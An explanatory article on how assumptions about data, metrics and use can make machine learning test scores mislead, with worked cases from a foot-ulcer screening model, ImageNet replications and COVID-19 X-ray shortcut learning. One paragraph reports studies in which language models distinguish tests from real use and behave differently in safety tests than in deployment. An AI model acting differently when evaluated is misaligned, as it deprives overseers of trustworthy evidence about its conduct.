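# Assumptions about data, metrics and use in machine learning evaluation, and how their failure misleads readers

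## What a machine learning result assumes about data, metrics and use

Machine learning makes computer programs by fitting them to examples. To build a program that recognises handwritten digits, for example, researchers collect thousands of small images, label each with the correct digit, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers largely match the labels. This adjustment is called training, and the resulting program is a model. Researchers then try the model on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. A metric, such as accuracy (the share of answers that are right), turns the model's answers on the test set into a number called a score. A typical machine learning paper reports one or more scores beside those of earlier models.

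Benchmarks go back to a funding problem at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. By the 1980s it had funded many grand promises about machines that would see and translate, and its staff needed to know whether anyone was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) recounts that DARPA settled on narrowly defined problems, public training data, and scoring on data that the competitors had not seen. Researchers now call this combination, together with a public ranking of models, a benchmark. Scientists have since used benchmark scores for much larger purposes, such as arguing about whether language models have general abilities and whether anyone can predict the course of a person's life.

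Most readers of a test score want to know how well the model will do on new cases, such as the next patient or photograph, and whether doing well on them is useful. Answering these questions from the score requires assumptions. If one of them is false, the score can mislead even if it was calculated correctly.

### From the test score to the expected error

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for its correct label. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each answer; the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The empirical error is the average loss over the n examples of the test set:

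R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With the simple loss this is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. The expected error is the average loss over the whole probability distribution of inputs and labels from which the test examples came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A model's expected error is its average error over an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. Nobody observes this directly, so the empirical error serves as an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make it a good estimate: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

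Researchers hold out test data so that it is independent of the model. Seldin (2026), in the textbook *Machine Learning*, illustrates the need for this with a model that labels each new case by copying the label of the most similar case in its training data. The model makes no mistakes on the training data, because each training example is most similar to itself, but it almost always makes some on new cases. A test set can also lose its independence later. Suppose a researcher is unhappy with one model's test score, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it scored better on the same test set. Because the researcher used the test set to choose the network, the network's score is a biased estimate of its performance on new cases. Seldin remarks that calling data a test set does not make it one, and recommends using fresh data or keeping the test data "in a locker" until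 the final evaluation.

It is hard to ensure that examples are independent draws from one distribution, and no direct test can confirm that they are. Twenty photographs of one patient's skin provide less information than one photograph each of twenty patients, though both count as n = 20. The effect of sample size, however, can be calculated. If a model's true error rate is 10%, its measured error rate on 100 independent examples will be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate about two times in three. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.3 points.

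These conditions are sufficient, though weaker ones are sometimes enough. For example, some reuse of a test set is tolerable if wider error margins are acceptable. Even when all three conditions hold, R(f) is only an average over the distribution that supplied the test data, and none of them implies that the model's future cases will come from the same distribution. Authors often justify that further assumption by calling their data "representative", a word in which Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found several distinct meanings, including typical, matching the population in its proportions, and covering every group. A dataset with patients of every age covers every age group but may badly misstate their proportions in the population.

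### Whether there is a distribution at all

Some critics object to the assumption that data are drawn from a probability distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, accept it as a useful idealisation for dice and roulette wheels but reject it even as an idealisation for data about people.

They argue that the supposed true distribution depends on which population one has in mind, and that authors seldom specify it. They trained models to predict income from US census data, some on the most recent year and some on the most recent four. In the four largest states, about 10% of individual predictions from well-tuned models differed by at least 10% depending on which data the model was trained on, yet accuracy on the following year's data was much the same. It is hard to see what fact about "the" distribution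 would settle which predictions were right.

Their other argument concerns rare profiles. Suppose only three of millions of borrowers share a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of those three happened to default. On the standard picture, if the distribution is the frequencies in the whole population, the true probability of default for that profile is two thirds. No sensible lender would want a model to reproduce that figure, because lenders want patterns that work well on average, and most future applicants will not be borrowers already on file.

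In place of the distribution Höltgen and Williamson put a finite population, sampled without replacement, like balls from an urn. Some l members of the population form the training set and the remaining k are the cases still to come. One then counts, over all possible ways of drawing the l members, the share of draws in which some candidate model's error rate on the training set differs from its error rate on the remaining cases by more than a tolerance ε. Adapting a classical theorem of Vladimir Vapnik's, they prove that if k is at least as large as l, and l is larger than 2/ε, this share is below

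9 · (2l)ʰ / h! · exp(−ε² l / 4)

where h measures how rich the set of candidate models is. For a fixed h the exponential term eventually wins, so with a large enough training set nearly every draw is a good guide to the rest.

The mathematics therefore stays almost the same, as they say themselves. But the finite version cannot show that the sample someone actually drew was a typical one. Last year's loan applicants, for example, are not a random sample from a decade of applicants. An author still needs an assumption about future data, but it becomes more concrete, because the author has to name a population and give reasons to think the sample resembles the rest of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka count random sampling from a population among the acceptable weaker forms of their own condition, and "distribution" is a mostly harmless shorthand for it.

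### What has to be added to a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their general account from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify the step from answers on a questionnaire to a claim about intelligence or personality. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement, here the scores of a set of models F. I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that must be true for the measurement to support it. A more ambitious inference requires more assumptions. The procedure is to state the inference and its assumptions, collect evidence for and against the assumptions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

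Freiesleben and Zezulka's example from sociology shows how far a conclusion may have to be narrowed. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out by age 15, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Inferring from these scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable requires, among other things, that there were enough data to find whatever patterns exist and that the survey had recorded the features that matter. Both are doubtful. The survey had 12,942 features, about three for every family. When Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the children and their families,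 they learned of one girl whose grades had beaten the prediction thanks to a strong social network outside her immediate family, which no survey question covered. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the scores support a narrower conclusion, that with the data typically available, predictions of this kind will often beat chance and will usually be poor.

For most published results the contents of A fall under three headings. (Finer divisions exist; Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google list six assumptions.)

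The data assumption is that the test data come from the same distribution as the data the system will be used on, and that they are independent of its training data. Distribution shift breaks this assumption when the data in use differ from the test data, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Leakage also breaks it, by giving the model information in training or testing that it would not have in use. Leakage of test items into the training data is called contamination. A less visible failure is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of what the label describes, such as snow in the background of every photograph of a wolf.

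The metric assumption is that a system with a better score on the chosen metric or label does more of what people want. The label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and the two can diverge. A metric can also weigh mistakes differently from the people they affect. A measure that tracked its goal well enough at first tends to stop doing so once developers use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Psychologists would treat these as problems of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is named after. A benchmark named for legal reasoning may cover only part of it, or its scores may depend on something else, such as familiarity with a question format. The second problem is difficult to detect because the irrelevant factor can raise or lower scores.

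The use assumption is that people will use the system as its developers tested it, and that this use will not change the outcomes or data later used to judge or retrain it. Staff may ignore the system's output or apply it to cases nobody tested. Acting on a prediction may prevent the predicted event. If the altered outcomes then become training data, they create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data used to train its successor.

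### One screening model, taken through all three

A hypothetical model screens people with diabetes and flags those at high risk of a foot ulcer within the year. Among people who will develop an ulcer, it flags 90% (its sensitivity), and among those who will not, it leaves 90% unflagged (its specificity). The developers measured both at a hospital foot clinic where the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who go on to have an ulcer, is 20%.

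Of 1,000 clinic patients, 200 will develop an ulcer, and the model flags 180 of them. Of the other 800 it flags 80 by mistake. That makes 260 alarms, of which 180, or 69%, are right. Now a network of general practices adopts the model for all its diabetic patients, among whom the prevalence is 2%. Of 1,000 patients 20 will develop an ulcer, and the model flags 18. It also flags 98 of the 980 who will not. Only 18 of 116 alarms are right, about 16%. In general, with prevalence p,

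share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Accuracy is 90% in both places, since the model is right about 900 people in each thousand. The AUC, another common metric, would not have shown the problem either. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking), so it does not depend on how common each kind of case is. A doctor who read "90% accurate" and assumed that an alarm was probably right would have been correct at the clinic and badly wrong in general practice. This is a mild failure of the data assumption, because the example keeps sensitivity and specificity the same in both places. With a different mix of patients, they might well change.

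The metric assumption matters because some errors do more harm than others. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire costs as much as 1,500 false alarms, and the ratio is higher for a more expensive house, so the right loss function depends on who is using the device. If one missed ulcer does as much harm as 50 needless check-ups, we can compare the original model, in general practice, with a second model that has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and with the policy of flagging nobody.

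| Per 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence | Missed ulcers | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 98 | 90% | 198 |
| Second model | 6 | 49 | 94.5% | 349 |
| Flag nobody | 20 | 0 | 98% | 1,000 |

When a missed ulcer counts as much as 50 false alarms, the most accurate of the three has the highest weighted error and the least accurate has the lowest. The factor of 50 is invented, but of the two models, the original has the lower weighted error at any factor above about 12. Reporting accuracy alone in effect sets the factor at one, so that a missed ulcer counts the same as a false alarm.

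The foot clinic example has so far assumed that nobody acts on the alarms. Suppose instead that doctors give every flagged patient protective shoes and regular care, and that this prevents half of the ulcers those patients would have had. The model flags the same 260 people, but the year's records now contain 110 ulcers instead of 200, with 90 among flagged patients and 20 among those the model missed. An auditor working from these records would compute a sensitivity of 82% and find that 35% of alarms were right, down from 69%. The model appears less accurate because its alarms led to treatment that prevented ulcers. If the treatment had worked every time, the only ulcers on record would be the 20 that the model missed, and its measured sensitivity would be zero. A developer who retrained the model on that year's records, without noting who had received treatment, would also be fitting it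 to data in which the warning signs appear less dangerous than they are.

The ulcer model gives the same output for the same patient record, whether the record comes from a test set or a clinic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, may not, because they can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 of them to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, and their AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.89. The models were asked to do this, so the result does not establish that they act on the distinction unprompted. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant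 difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

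## ImageNet: image classifiers tested on a second set of photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. The name usually refers to the part used in a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories with roughly 1,000 training photographs each. Many categories are narrow, and 147 are kinds of dog. A model has to name the category of each photograph. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's first guess matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its five best guesses does.

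In 2012 an eight-layer neural network, now called AlexNet, beat the other entrants in the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), this result started the "deep learning revolution". AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 57%, and by 2018 the best models had reached 83%. Researchers took the rise as evidence that computers were getting better at recognising objects in photographs generally, and from 2015 some wrote that models had surpassed human performance.

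These readings depend on the data assumption. One half of it was doubtful because, for nearly a decade, thousands of researchers had tuned their models while checking them against the same test photographs, whose labels were public. Part of the rise in accuracy might therefore disappear on other photographs.

### Building a second test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, matching the originals as closely as they could. CIFAR-10 is a smaller benchmark of 60,000 thumbnail pictures in ten categories, such as frog and truck.

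"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original test set, using the same style of search and keeping only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then reviewed the photographs, as workers there had done for the original ImageNet. Each worker saw the definition of a category and a grid of 48 photographs, and clicked on those that belonged to the category. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who clicked on it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly the photograph shows what the label names.

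The grids also contained photographs from the original test set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each category, they picked ten new photographs whose frequencies were distributed like the originals'. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they picked four new ones from that range. They then checked the 10,000 new photographs by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

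CIFAR-10 required a different procedure. Its pictures came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, where they are grouped under some 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 pictures to their keywords and drew new ones in the same proportions. The proportions mattered because the most common keyword in the airplane category is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One author took the role of the original student annotators and chose about 9,000 candidates, and another took the role of the supervising researchers and rejected the unclear ones. After removing near-copies of the old pictures, they kept about 2,000. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete, so that existing models could not influence the selection.

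Every model did worse on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The competition's best entries had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

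### Three possible sources of the drop

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its distribution. For any one model, the drop in accuracy splits into three parts:

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

Here acc(D) is one minus the expected error. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much a model's score on the old photographs exceeds its accuracy on their source because researchers tuned it to those photographs. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new photographs come from a harder source than the old ones. The third is sampling error. With 10,000 new photographs, it is at most about one point in either direction at 95% confidence, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

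One model's two scores cannot separate adaptivity from distribution, but the scores of many models can help. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same photographs. If the tuning had produced hollow gains, the later models would show the largest drops, and a plot of new accuracy against old would flatten towards the top. Recht and colleagues found nearly straight lines and few changes in the order of the models. For ImageNet the line is

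new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. The formula predicts that a model scoring 80% on the old set will score 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one, and that a model scoring 70% will score 57.5%. Ten points gained on the old set were therefore worth about eleven on the new one, and the drop shrank from 12.5 points to 11.4. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptivity was an unlikely explanation, though they pointed out one version that their data could not exclude, in which reuse of the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

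The slope needs some care. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise, which they do not present as the true explanation. Each photograph has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. A classifier gets a photograph of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

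Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising μ, which makes the photographs harder, lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing their order. Strong classifiers lose fewer points than middling ones, because accuracies bunch up near 100%. Suppose the new photographs are just hard enough to lower a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 68.6%, with σ unchanged. By the formula, the best model then falls from 82.9% to 72.3% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 42.3%, close to the measured 72.2% and 44.0%. The slope between the two predicted points is about 1.14. A slope a little above 1 is thus roughly what a uniformly harder test would produce if later models were no more overfitted than earlier ones. Such a slope counts against the suspicion that later models' gains came from overfitting, but it is weak evidence for the further claim, which Recht and colleagues also made, that robustness improves as accuracy rises.

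That left the distribution gap, and its cause was hard to find on CIFAR-10, where widely used models lost about 8 points on the new pictures. The old test set contained near-copies of training pictures, but these inflated a typical score by only 0.6 points. Retuning a model recovered at most half a point, and adding half of the new pictures to its training data recovered between 0.2 and 0.5 points. A network trained to tell old test pictures from new ones was right at most 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest pictures from both sets did slightly better on the new ones.

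For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues assembled two further test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only the selection rule.

| Rule for choosing ten photographs per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any photograph with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
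| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The labels in all three sets are correct, but the choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks that came after AlexNet's generation. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers could not generalize to slightly harder photographs. But the original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, a little below the matched set's 0.73, so if selection frequency tracks difficulty, the matched photographs should have been no harder than the originals.

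### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the selection frequencies. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is only an estimate of how often workers in general would click on the photograph, and matching photographs on a noisy estimate introduces a bias.

They explain it with a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Someone who wanted fair coins that "match" the trick coins would pick exactly these. The recorded flips would not distinguish the two groups, but ten more flips of each coin would.

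The pool of Flickr photographs contained many poor ones, whereas the original ImageNet photographs had already passed a filter. A Flickr photograph with a reading of 0.75 was probably a somewhat worse photograph that its workers happened to rate too high, while an original with the same reading was more likely a better one that its workers happened to rate too low. Pairing photographs by their readings therefore fills the new set with photographs that are worse than the originals they are paired with.

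Engstrom and colleagues analyze a case where true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which is shifted toward higher frequencies, in the original set. With n workers per photograph, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the remaining (α + β)/(n + α + β) has the unfiltered pool's distribution. If α and β are both 2 and there are ten workers, 4/14, or 29%, of the matched set is in effect unfiltered. Adding workers reduces that share but never brings it to zero.

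To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues put old and new photographs in the same grids and showed each photograph to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new. Both figures are higher than those of Recht and colleagues, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and screened their workers. But the workers could not tell which set a photograph came from, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the sets to the change in procedure. The original data also contained traces of the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was causing the gap.

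They then estimated how the classifiers would have scored on new photographs with the same true selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting by the 40-worker readings cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings are still somewhat noisy, so this must correct too little. The jackknife, a standard technique that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

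The correction rules out the most alarming reading of the first study, that classifiers lost 11 points or more on photographs equivalent to those in the test. The photographs were not equivalent, and about 8 of the 11.7 points were associated with a difference that human workers could also see. The correction strengthens the finding that accuracy depends heavily on how a dataset's makers pick their photographs, since a difference of under 5 points in selection frequency was enough to produce those 8 points. The corrected slope, which bears on overfitting, is 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. There is still no sign that later gains failed to carry over to new photographs, but the data no longer favour a slope above 1 and would also fit one slightly below it. The remaining 3.6 points could include some adaptivity, some real difference between the sets, or noise that the correction left out, such as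 the tendency of some workers to click more readily than others. The correction does not affect the CIFAR-10 result, because Recht and colleagues built that set without selection frequencies.

### What the labels rewarded

Both studies scored classifiers by how often they agreed with ImageNet-style labels, which relies on the metric assumption that more agreement means better recognition. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) examined the labels themselves. Each photograph has only one label, although many show several objects, so a picture of a desk with a lamp, a keyboard and a monitor may count only as "monitor". The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time without seeing the alternatives, and so accepted "quill" for a feather boa. A few categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Allowing a model five guesses does not solve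 the problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog on a street for which a model proposes two kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the answer still counts as an error if the official label is something else.

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 photographs on which most papers report their scores. They used a group of models to propose labels, kept the original label wherever the models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 photographs to annotators, who saw up to eight candidate labels together. Five people judged each candidate. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and they dropped the rest because they had no acceptable label. About 29% of the relabelled photographs showed several objects or belonged to a duplicated category. The new metric, ReaL accuracy, counts a model's first guess as right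 if it matches any of the accepted labels.

Each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. When the best models disagreed with the original labels and the new annotations included only one of the two answers, it was more often the model's. Labels proposed by models might be biased in favour of models. To guard against this, Beyer and colleagues always included the original label among the candidates, and checked on 256 photographs, labelled by five experts, that the proposals covered about 97% of the right answers.

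They also explained some of the missing progress. A classifier that recognised every object in a photograph and named one at random would match the official label on only 30% of the photographs labelled "desktop computer", since most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the strongest models of the day, matched it on 71%. To do that, a model must have picked up cues to which of several correct answers ImageNet's procedure tended to record. A replication like that of Recht and colleagues would probably miss this kind of overfitting. They reproduced the whole procedure, including the search queries and the annotation task, so a model that had learned these cues would do better on the new photographs too.

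### Rankings and accuracies

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks that critics of benchmarks have focused on accuracy when they should have looked at rankings. In an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts nearly all of their criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers ignored statisticians' advice about test sets, and the field advanced anyway. He explains this by arguing that models' rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though their accuracies do not, and he considers rankings the real contribution of benchmarks to the science.

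To test whether image classifiers keep their ImageNet ranking on very different data, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while keeping its scale of 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. They chose categories that do not occur in ImageNet, took pictures from a crawl of the web, and assigned labels by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, so no human checked any picture against its label. A network could identify which of the two datasets a picture came from 97% of the time. They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s. They fixed the same tuning budget for every design in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting the designs until the ImageNet ranking appeared.

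Accuracies on ImageNot ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative accuracies were nearly the same, with the best design scoring about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on each. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot instead, they would probably have recognised the same designs as advances.

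Messy labels can leave a ranking intact because labels that are wrong at random pull all scores towards chance without changing their order. On a task with two categories where one label in five is wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 68%. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's department reports a proof that, with unreliable annotators, collecting a single label per example is best for ranking. The errors that Beyer and colleagues found are a harder case because they are systematic, and a model can learn them. Even so, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with higher ReaL accuracy, and Freiesleben and Zezulka find rankings largely consistent across top-1, top-5 and multi-label scoring, with differences only in finer comparisons.

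The ImageNot result is about designs trained afresh on the new data, so it does not directly apply to someone choosing a finished model to download. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among ready-made models that link images and text, found that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy missed changes in their order from one dataset to the next. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which designs retrained on small, older datasets did not fully keep their ImageNet order, although the correlation was strong. Some of their own nine designs score almost the same on ImageNet, and when they trained all nine on CIFAR-10 several times, the error margins of most of the best ones overlapped. This makes the order among such close designs less certain than the overall trend. They also warn against extending their finding to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

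### Why language models may be different

Hardt doubts that rankings have remained stable for large language models. ImageNet competitors mostly trained on the same photographs, so a better score pointed to a better design. Language models train on vast and largely undisclosed collections of text, and one may outscore another because its developers trained it on more material resembling the test, even if that material included none of the test questions. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test, to give them all the same preparation.

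Developers also now report results over many tasks at once, and combining them into a single ranking raises the same difficulties as combining votes. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A places 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.33, and leads B, which places 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

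His last worry is about using models to judge other models. Developers do this as models overtake the people who evaluate them, but the judges favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a sample of human judgements. However, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction at most halves the number of human judgements needed.

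### What an ImageNet score supported

A reader who saw in 2018 that a new model had scored 82.9% could reasonably have concluded that its design was better than AlexNet's, and that it would probably still perform better if someone retrained both on other large collections of pictures. Later evidence has mostly supported that conclusion.

Small differences in accuracy were much weaker evidence that one model was better than another. On the old test set, a model with 82.9% ranked first and one with 82.5% ranked fourth. On the set built by Recht and colleagues, both scored 72.2% to one decimal place, and the model that had ranked fourth ranked first. Beyer and colleagues found that among the highest-scoring models, where researchers were competing over such margins, a one-point gain on the original labels shrank to about half a point with better labels.

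The reader also could not take 82.9% as the share of their own photographs that the model would get right, because the figure was specific to one way of collecting and filtering pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt note that standard ImageNet models lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, a test set that shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. A claim of superhuman performance had the same weakness, and it also relied on marking people wrong whenever they named an object in the picture other than the labeled one. Anyone planning to use the model would have had to test it on photographs from the setting where they would use it.

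## Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 that learned where an image came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals were short of RT-PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material and were the standard way to diagnose the disease. Chest X-rays were cheap and widely available, and many hospitals also had CT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the body. Researchers therefore trained image classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in X-rays and CT scans, often starting from networks already trained on ImageNet.

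Researchers published hundreds of papers on machine learning for COVID-19 chest imaging in 2020, and many reported nearly perfect scores. Roberts and colleagues' 2020 preprint, an early version of a review discussed below, lists accuracies of 88% to 99% for the most popular network designs on X-rays, and AUCs of up to 1.00 on CT scans. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, a rapid review from October 2020, credited such systems with "superior sensitivity" to RT-PCR, citing a CT model that detected 90% of cases, compared with 71% to 80% for RT-PCR. Roberts and colleagues object to such comparisons because the labels often come from RT-PCR itself. A model that correctly flags a patient whom RT-PCR missed is then marked wrong.

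### Positives from one collection, negatives from another

COVID-19 was new and images of it were scarce, so researchers usually took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. A popular source of positive X-rays was a public GitHub repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which its makers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific articles. For negative X-rays, many researchers used ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.

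Images from the two collections differ in ways unrelated to disease. For example, an image cropped from a journal article may have an arrow on it, and hospitals position patients and process images differently. In the merged dataset, any such difference is a shortcut, because a model that recognises the collection can label every image correctly without using the lungs.

In some studies the shortcut was the patients' age. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 studies in their preprint took their comparison images from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, usually without mentioning it. A model trained on these children and on adults with COVID-19 can do well by telling children from adults. The preprint also describes an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the X-rays and could still identify which public collection an image came from, with AUCs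 between 0.92 and 0.9997.

### An earlier warning from pneumonia

Two years before the pandemic, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from each of the other two sources. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

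A network trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

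Consider a rule that ignores the picture and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

AUC = ½ × (share of positives from Mount Sinai + share of negatives from NIH)

Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positive images and NIH supplied 80% of the negative ones, so classifying images by source alone gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. In the merged COVID-19 datasets, where one collection supplied all the positives and another all the negatives, classifying by source alone gives an AUC of 1.

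The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on test images from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined figure was higher than either hospital's alone because most pairs of a positive and a negative image came from different hospitals, and the model could rank those pairs by hospital.

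To test this explanation, they drew new samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below applies the formula above to these samples.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Model's AUC on the same two hospitals | Model's AUC in Indiana |
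|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the model did about equally well on test images from those hospitals and from Indiana. When the rates differed, knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, and the model's score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores appear to fall as the difference in rates grows, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the error margins overlap, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

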